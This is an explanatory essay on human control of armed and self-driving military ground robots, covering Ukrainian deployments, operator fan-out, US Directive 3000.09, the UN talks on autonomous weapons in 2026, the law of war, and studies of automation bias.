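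### Stop or continue

If every link fails, the robot can only respond as its designers programmed it to, as the bomb-disposal robots did. In Ukraine, however, the enemy can choose when and where the links fail.

If a robot stops when its signal is jammed, Russian forces can easily halt it in the open, where a drone can destroy it. This is especially dangerous if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier who can't walk. If the robot continues, it may get the soldier to safety, but nobody can steer it around a new crater or a person lying in the road. For a supply run on a familiar route, continuing is often the better choice.

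If an armed robot's gun locks when the control link fails, the enemy can disarm the robot by jamming the link. Jamming therefore gives commanders a reason to automate firing as well as driving, so that the gun works without the link.

So far the clearest progress has been in driving. Steering one of these robots takes hours of concentration, and a single mistake can ruin the mission, according to the National Guard corps quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's 2026 report on the Lava regiment's self-driving robot. One robot travelled for 88.5 hours over 18 supply trips in a month, almost five hours per trip (Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*).

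Lava's robot carried supplies along a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions and drove 93 per cent of it without an operator, as Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator* reports. A different robot first scanned the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to make a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed the model, using cameras to recognise the road and obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and speed, and took over for 1.4 kilometres. UA.News wrongly describes the journey as one "without operator intervention".

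Because the method needs a scan, it is better suited to a regular supply road than to an attack over new ground. Lava called its mission the first of its kind, but only weeks earlier Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, had said that its own system's first combat mission, a 17-hour route, was "maybe" the world's first (Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Both claims come from organisations with a stake in the technology.

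### How many robots one person can control

Andrii Kopach, who commands Lava's ground-robot battalion, says that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". His eventual goal is for one dispatcher to manage several robots. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula for it:

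fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone + time it needs attention) / time it needs attention

If a robot can drive for 60 seconds before it needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, its fan-out is (60 + 20) / 20 = 4. The operator spends 20 seconds on each of four robots and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out. A tele-operated robot can be left alone for almost no time, so its fan-out is close to one robot per operator, which is how Khartiia staffed the attack at Lyptsi.

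In this example, one operator can control at most four robots, but planning for four would be poor staffing because the operator would be busy every second. Studies cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that performance drops significantly once people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three robots would take up 75 per cent of the operator's time, and two would take up 50 per cent.

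The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four highly automated aircraft. A vehicle might have to wait because the operator was helping another one, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed help. They added the waiting time to the attention time:

fan-out = time left alone / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 4 to 60 / 40 + 1 = 2.5. In their simulation, including waits cut the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening.

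People also step in before a robot needs them. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run unattended, but found that users left them alone for less time than that. Users saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) likewise found that a robot's ability sets only an upper limit, and that the operator's estimate of that ability also matters.

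The formula can give too high a fan-out, as Lava's figures show. If the robot drove at a steady speed and needed attention for only 1.4 of 20 kilometres, the fan-out would be about 14, but a dispatcher also has to watch the rest of the journey. UA.News reports that self-driving lets operators pay more attention to mines and drone ambushes. A unit that uses the spare time to add robots loses some of that benefit.

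Averages are most misleading when two robots need a firing decision at once. In the example, each of the four robots needs attention a quarter of the time. If those moments are random and independent, whenever one robot needs the operator, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. An enemy assault would raise that chance, because several robots would detect attackers at the same time.

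A supply robot can usually wait 20 seconds at a junction, but an armed one may not have that long, since a man on foot covers about 28 metres in that time. Without a second operator, the waiting robot must either hold its fire and perhaps lose the position, or fire by default, which puts the human on the loop at best. An overloaded operator therefore creates the same choice as a jammed link.

### Do the robots find their own targets?

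Ukraine has used armed ground robots. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*, citing the Telegraph, quotes the commander of a company that operated one with a heavy machine gun, the DevDroid TW 12.7. He said it defended front-line positions for 45 days. It left every two days for maintenance and ammunition. He also said the Russians never realised it was a robot. If so, they had no particular reason to jam it. A soldier can control it from up to 15 miles away, and LBC says artificial intelligence helps it cross rough ground.

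Manufacturers' claims need more care. Frontline Robotics makes the Buria, a grenade-launcher turret that can ride on a ground robot. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) says that the turret can "operate autonomously for up to 48 hours" and store data on 256 targets. But Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics describes two operators driving the robot from 20 to 50 kilometres away, a fan-out of half a robot per operator. The 48 hours may refer to battery life, and a stored target can be a position that a person entered. Neither figure shows that the turret can recognise a soldier or decide to fire.

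In August 2026 the Defence Ministry announced combat tests of robots armed with two Kalashnikov rifles each. It reported confirmed use against "sleeper" drones, which wait in ambush, but did not claim that the robots chose their targets (Censor.NET's *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026)). The Khyzhak, a remote-controlled machine gun that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones, has software that helps with tracking, but UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes it mounted on a helicopter rather than a ground robot.

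None of these accounts documents a ground robot that selected and attacked a person by itself. Units may have reasons to keep such a test secret, so the lack of a documented case doesn't show that it has never happened. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's artificial intelligence centre, told the Associated Press that equipment must be able to work under heavy jamming and that AI can automate part of the process of finding and striking a target. He said the aim was effectiveness and not complete autonomy, which leaves open whether a person will still decide whether to fire.

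## 2012–2026: what rules on human control require

No treaty requires a person to make the decision to fire, which is partly why Tsvok could leave open whether one always will. Official texts on weapons seldom explicitly require a human in the loop. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN negotiators have been using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The law of war regulates the choice of targets but doesn't specify who or what must fire the weapon.

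### Two texts from November 2012

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November 2012. *Losing Humanity* popularized the distinction between weapons with a human in, on or out of the loop, and called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from fighters, would lack compassion, and would leave nobody who could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

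Human Rights Watch proposed banning weapons with the human out of the loop, along with those whose supervisor was on the loop only in name. The ban would not have covered robots that fired only on a person's command, so armies could have kept SWORDS and the gun towers around Gaza.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which set conditions for building autonomous weapons instead of banning them. It binds only the American military. The department reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who had led the original drafting group, this was the first major update since 2012. The directive's definitions include neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop".

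The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override, so the definition covers systems with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version drops the word "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so little has changed.

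A *semi-autonomous* weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match those with a human in the loop, but the category is looser. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. The category includes missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that their seekers will detect only the chosen target. The operator must therefore keep the *decide* function but may give up much of the rest, including any chance to abort the attack.

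### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

A flexible word is useful because nobody can approve each shot of a gun that has half a second to stop a rocket, but a commander can judge beforehand whether friendly aircraft will be in the way. The flexibility also makes the rule hard to break. A commander who sent an armed robot into a street could claim that he exercised judgement when he sent it, even if he never saw the people it shot. A critic would have no fixed standard for showing that this was too little.

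Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The controls must show clearly which actions the machine will perform and which are left to the operator. They must also show the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. This requirement applies however they buy the weapon, so it would have covered SWORDS, which the Army developed quickly to meet an urgent request.

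The phrase "human in the loop" does appear in a newer American document, where it describes a practice the military may move away from. The document is a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, and that Bloomberg reviewed. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says a human initiates actions in current systems and envisages a change to systems where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

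If the action is an attack, the human would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". But targeting involves many other actions, such as pointing a camera or proposing a target, and it is unclear from the reported passages which of them the machines would start. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. The department can also choose which decisions count as "critical" and therefore need a person.

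On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

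The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person who monitors and corrects is on the loop. If a new directive applied this definition to weapons, it could accept supervision where commanders now expect to approve each target.

### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons escape review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intends and that lawyers have reviewed it. The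 directive does not prohibit weapons that select people as targets, but it requires them to go through this process.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attack, if they fire only at equipment, such as missiles and drones. The 2023 version extended the second exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

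Under this exemption, a ground robot could shoot down attacking drones by itself without the senior officials reviewing it, as long as a supervisor could stop it. That would be very useful on a Ukrainian supply road. But bullets that miss a drone could hit bystanders, and the exemption depends on what the gun is aimed at, regardless of who is nearby.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. Later that year, a department spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the reviewers have rejected a weapon.

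The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides manually. An ordinary PackBot is unarmed, and a robotic bulldozer like Israel's Panda would probably count as unarmed too, although it can destroy a house.

### When a weapon loses communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive had a rule for armed robots that lose their control link. If communications were failing, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform could attack only targets that an authorised human had already selected.

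This rule was useful, but it did not require the gun to lock if the link failed. An operator might have selected a man carrying a rifle, who put up his hands after the link failed. If the gun still shot him, it would have complied with the rule because a human had selected him, but the attack could have been unlawful.

The 2023 version leaves the clause out. It requires designers to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures, including jamming and degraded communications. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

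The omission has a limited effect. A gun that chose new targets after losing its link would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review because the exemptions do not allow people as targets. But the designer of a remote-controlled gun, who could find the rule in a single clause of the old text, now has to work it out from several provisions. The glossary also states that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", which an engineer could cite in support of a gun that keeps working under jamming.

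### Three machines under the directive

The directive does not bind Israel, but applying it to Israeli machines as well as SWORDS shows what the Pentagon's rules would require of such weapons. The classifications are interpretations of the 2023 text, since the department has not published rulings on these cases.

| Machine | Who selects the target | Likely classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
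| SWORDS-type robot | Operator, from the video | Semi-autonomous, or outside the directive if every function is manual | No |
| Remotely fired tower gun | Operator and officer | Semi-autonomous; sensors may direct the operator to a spot | No |
| Remotely detonated vehicle | Commander, before the vehicle sets off | Semi-autonomous, or excluded as a munition that a person guides | No |

SWORDS is a borderline case because the directive's statement of purpose mentions remotely operated armed platforms, while its rules cover only weapons with some autonomy. The launcher at al-Aroub, whose software tracks a person and times the shot, fits the semi-autonomous category more clearly. If an army set a tower to fire by itself at anyone who crossed a line, the tower would be autonomous, but it would not qualify for the base-defence exemption because its targets would be people.

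The directive covers little once a person has chosen the target, as the use of explosive vehicles shows. Its guidelines aim to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. If a commander orders a house destroyed on poor evidence and the vehicle destroys it, the engagement was intended. Deaths in the house next door might count as unintended, because the definition includes unlawful levels of collateral damage. For the choice of the house itself, the directive only refers commanders to the law of war and their rules of engagement.

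### The UN talks up to September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". This allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one to work on the same document. Under the December 2025 version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), states could use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war. They could not acquire any that were unable to comply, apart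 from a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. The text also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control.

"Context-appropriate", like "appropriate" in the American directive, does not establish whether a person must approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that early in 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. If existing law required human control, the requirement would apply to every weapon, including a remote-controlled robot whose operator barely understood what he was shooting at, but a duty specific to autonomous weapons would not protect that operator's victims.

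The chair also put the word "identify" back into the definition, which now covered weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Some delegations feared that this would narrow the definition, which might then exclude a weapon that chose whom to shoot from a group of fighters a person had identified. The chair added a paragraph to address the concern.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, their chair later told a preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 countries had accepted a text defining the weapons. But governments could accept the text and still disagree about what it required. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require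 "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

Supporters of a treaty found the draft useful but incomplete. In a statement to the September session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's mix of prohibitions and regulations and its emphasis on the human role. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted stronger limits. A working paper described by ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature".

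That phrase covers objects such as tanks and military bases. A house that fighters have taken over is a military objective because of its use. The ICRC's proposal would therefore bar an autonomous vehicle from selecting such a house as a target, but a commander could still send a remotely detonated vehicle to destroy it, subject to the ordinary rules.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The talks ran through the last night, and on Saturday morning the delegates agreed to a weaker plan, under which the experts would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated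 Press report carried by WFTV.

The conference president said some delegates objected to the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on a word that Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates as "develop". The experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but the parties have not promised to make it one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

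The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia probably did most to slow the conference, as its procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to start negotiations to Russia alone, but the reported positions of the United States and Israel suggest that they would have withheld consensus anyway.

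All three had resisted a treaty for years. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a response to the 2023 directive, lists them alongside Australia, China, India, Iran, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Treaty supporters reply that this law places duties on people and states, and that when a machine chooses the target, it becomes unclear who has broken them.

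Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Ukraine could hold that position and still automate more of its ground robots, since a protocol might permit autonomous weapons that attack equipment and would not restrict self-driving supply vehicles.

Published counts of the states in favour vary because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Press reports put the number supporting binding rules at the conference at about 100. The ICRC cited 163 that had backed an October call to negotiate an instrument from a General Assembly committee, which includes states outside the convention and decides by majority vote. The convention's members decide by consensus in Geneva, so a single objection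 can block a treaty there however many states support it. The treaty's supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the main military powers could then decline to join.

### Why most remote-controlled robots would escape a treaty

Even a strong treaty would not restrict most of the robots used in Iraq, Gaza and Ukraine. The weapons under discussion are those that select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) contrasts them with a remotely operated drone, whose operator may make every decision about targets and force. The same applies to a gun on a tower or an M113 with a radio detonator.

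Campaigners draw the line there because a ban on all remote-controlled weapons would cover machines that armies have used for decades, and far fewer states would support it. Remote control can also protect soldiers without giving up human judgement. But a treaty on "killer robots" would not remedy what happened in Tel al-Hawa or along the Gaza fence, where humans chose the targets, as far as anyone has documented.

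A treaty could still affect a remote-controlled robot if its owner added an autonomous mode. Inspectors would find this hard to detect, because a robot can look the same in both modes, as the Super aEgis II does, for example. The American directive deals with the problem on paper by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous. Verifying an international agreement would require access to software or to records of how each shot came about, and armies are unlikely to hand over either willingly.

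### The law that already applies

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. Directive 3000.09 separately requires a legal review whenever the American military buys or modifies a weapon that the directive covers.

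Reviewers can catch a weapon that nobody could aim properly, but most tele-operated robots would pass. A machine gun on a TALON can hit a lawful target, and so can a vehicle that carries a ton of explosives to an isolated bunker. The reviewers might restrict the explosive vehicle to places where few civilians live, but they could not approve or reject each building in advance. They would also have to examine the whole system. The M249 and the TALON were each lawful already, but together they raised the new question of whether a person could identify targets through the cameras.

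States carry out these reviews themselves, rarely publish them, and are under pressure to finish them quickly. In September 2026 the American defence secretary told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a new radio jammer but too short for a gun that picks its own targets. Weapons that soldiers improvise, such as the scout robots some reportedly strapped mines to in Iraq, may not be reviewed.

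Under the 1977 protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The operator of a tower gun therefore may not target a blurred figure in a field unless other evidence removes the doubt.

Remote control may make the duty of precaution stricter. How much checking is *feasible* depends partly on the danger of waiting. Supporters of SWORDS argued that an operator who risks only a robot can wait for a better view. If so, the law may oblige him to wait. Armies could object that losing the robot might endanger the troops who depend on it. That is sometimes true, but the objection is weak when an operator is using a gun tower to watch one man several hundred metres away.

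**Individual and command responsibility.** An operator who knowingly shoots a civilian commits a war crime, and an officer who orders the shot is also responsible. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, commanders can also be guilty of crimes by troops under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Israel, Russia and the United States do not belong to the court, but it claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza. Customary law, which binds all states, also includes versions of command responsibility.

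These rules fit a remote-controlled weapon fairly well, since somebody always fired it and somebody usually gave permission. The case against the person who detonates an M113 beside a house would be weak if he could not tell that his order was unlawful, as may happen. The commander who chose the house had the intelligence and would be the more natural defendant. But if the operator sees a family at the door and detonates the vehicle anyway, he cannot rely on the order, because an order is no defence to a manifestly unlawful killing.

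Sometimes there may be no one to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some courts, recklessness. If an officer had a farmer killed because he reasonably but mistakenly believed the man was planting a bomb, both the officer and the robot's operator may be innocent. Command responsibility would not apply either, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. There may also be no one to convict if a wiring fault fires a gun. A state may still owe compensation if it has broken the law of war, and a military court can punish carelessness under national law.

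Remote control ought at least to make such cases easier to investigate, because a console can record the video, the commands and the officer's permission, while a rifleman's view of a shooting exists only in his memory. The 2023 directive requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, but it gives the family of someone shot by remote control no right to see the recording.

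## What a human decision does and does not guarantee

Most remote-controlled robots escape the proposed rules on autonomous weapons because a person already decides when to fire. Officials who point to the human in the loop usually mean to reassure people about more than that. They imply that the person will choose targets well, or at least that somebody will answer for a bad choice. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

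1. The weapon cannot use force until a person acts.
2. That person can identify the target.
3. That person can judge whether the attack is lawful.
4. That person has the time and the freedom to refuse.
5. Others can hold that person responsible afterwards.

Only the first premise follows from the definition of a human in the loop. The others depend on the cameras, training, orders and courts, so they need separate evidence.

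### Acting before the weapon fires

Tele-operated guns usually fire only when a human commands them to, and no account describes SWORDS firing without a command. Requiring a human command can prevent unwanted shots, but it can't ensure that the gun fires when the operator wants it to. On 7 October 2023, lookouts around Gaza couldn't fire their remote-controlled guns because the gun towers had been disabled.

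A person can also act without deciding to fire. This happened in Iraq in 2003 with Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Patriot is not a remote-controlled robot, but its crews also work from screens and depend on what the machine shows them. In late March and early April, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing two British airmen and a US Navy lieutenant, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

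*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, explains how the Navy jet came to be hit. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect put a human back in the loop, because nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

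Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

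The Patriot missile could not launch until a person acted, but the person who acted had not decided to fire. The premise must therefore include the condition that the person knows what the act will do. A gun with its own trigger, or with an arming sequence like that of SWORDS, meets this condition much more easily than Patriot did. The risk of unintended firing grows when the same button or order has different effects in different modes of a weapon.

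### Identifying the target

Identifying targets is harder than it looks, even for a careful operator with a good camera, because most of the people in view are usually not targets. In an invented example, an operator watches a district for some days and sees 1,000 people, 10 of them armed. The operator is right 95 per cent of the time, whether the person is armed or unarmed.

| | People | Judged armed | Judged unarmed |
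|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Unarmed | 990 | 49.5 | 940.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 941 |

The operator judges about 59 people to be armed, but about 50 of them are not. An operator who is right 95 per cent of the time is therefore wrong about 84 per cent of the people he or she judges to be armed. Unarmed people outnumber the 10 armed people by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more mistaken identifications than correct ones. To be right about even half of those judged armed, the operator could mistake no more than about 1 in 100 unarmed people for armed ones.

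Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites Defense Science Board figures showing that the first 30 days of combat in 2003 included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, or somewhat higher if many of the flights never came near a Patriot. Hawley counts these two among only 11 engagements, so Patriot hit a friendly aircraft almost a fifth of the times it fired.

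Operators can reply that they don't pick people at random from a crowd. Intelligence may direct the camera to a house that fighters use, where a larger share of the people are likely to be armed. If 500 of the 1,000 people were armed, the same operator would judge 500 to be armed and be wrong about only 25 of them. An operator can also watch for longer or ask someone else to look. Suppose a commander with the same accuracy independently checks the 59 people judged to be armed in the original example. The commander would also judge about 9 armed and 2.5 unarmed people to be armed, so the share of mistakes would fall from 84 to about 22 per cent.

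A second person helps most when he has another source of information, such as a drone overhead or a patrol that knows the neighbourhood. A commander who watches the same blurred video as the operator will tend to make the same mistakes, and one who hears only the operator's description may not be checking anything.

An armed person is not necessarily a lawful target, since a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals may carry a rifle. Because of latency, even a correct identification describes the person as he was a moment earlier.

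### Judging whether the attack is lawful

An operator who has correctly identified a fighter may still not know enough to apply the law. To judge proportionality, the operator needs to know what the commander hopes to gain, and often doesn't. The commander may know the expected gain but not who is nearby. With the explosive M113s in Gaza City, neither of them could tell from a street camera who was inside the houses.

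Defenders of human control can fairly argue that no one person needs to know everything, because the law of war divides duties among those who plan, order and carry out an attack. The operator's main duties are to refuse a clearly unlawful order and to stop the attack if the facts change. This argument holds if the commander learns what the operator sees and the operator learns why the commander wants the attack. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has done the checking.

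People also seem unwilling to hand moral questions to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, some participants received advice from a robot and others from a human. Those in the robot group often doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The study reports that nobody in that group mentioned following the robot blindly, and that those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

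Few people would say they follow anything blindly, so these answers can't show how much the advice influenced them. Still, operators may well keep their own moral judgement while relying on a machine for the facts. That would be only a partial safeguard, because an operator who wrongly believes that a man is carrying a rocket launcher can apply the law carefully and still kill a civilian.

### Time to refuse, and the pull of the machine's advice

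In the first Patriot shootdown, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired under self-defence rules, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A crew that thinks a missile is heading for its radar may have little time to decide and has a strong reason not to wait.

Hawley writes that the Army had also encouraged the crews to trust the system without question, and that their training rewarded set drills more than critical thinking. A general at the air-defence school described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment.

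Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on such a system *automation bias*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead people to favour a system's suggestion even when they have information that contradicts it. Several experiments have tried to measure this bias in military settings.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, later a journal article), tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by details such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the details hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either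 an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their response to the algorithm depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand the technology.

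A switch could be correct, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. The experiment is better evidence about who takes an algorithm's advice than about how often trained soldiers would follow bad advice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger effect. Participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before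 deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell below chance in the second experiment because the robot disagreed at random. Whenever it disagreed with a participant who had been right, it was wrong, so people who always gave in would have scored only about 35 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid on a screen.

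These results are striking, but participants had only their memory of an image that had flashed past, whereas an operator with a zoom camera can look again. Those who reversed their answers had an average initial confidence of about 50 per cent. Participants were also not told how they were doing, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues also point out that their task did not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include soldiers.

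*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the aircraft task from the nine-country survey. It compares them with 702 people from that survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

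Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following wrong advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. The model adjusts for practice scores, which were much higher among the cadets, and for background knowledge of AI. But the surveys were three years apart, and the study didn't randomly assign people to military training, so it can't establish that the training caused the difference.

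The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. It would mean that people reject correct advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. If about half the advice was correct, it would also mean that participants rejected roughly 90 per cent of the correct advice. That share is so high that the count may include trials in which participants kept a correct answer that the algorithm agreed with.

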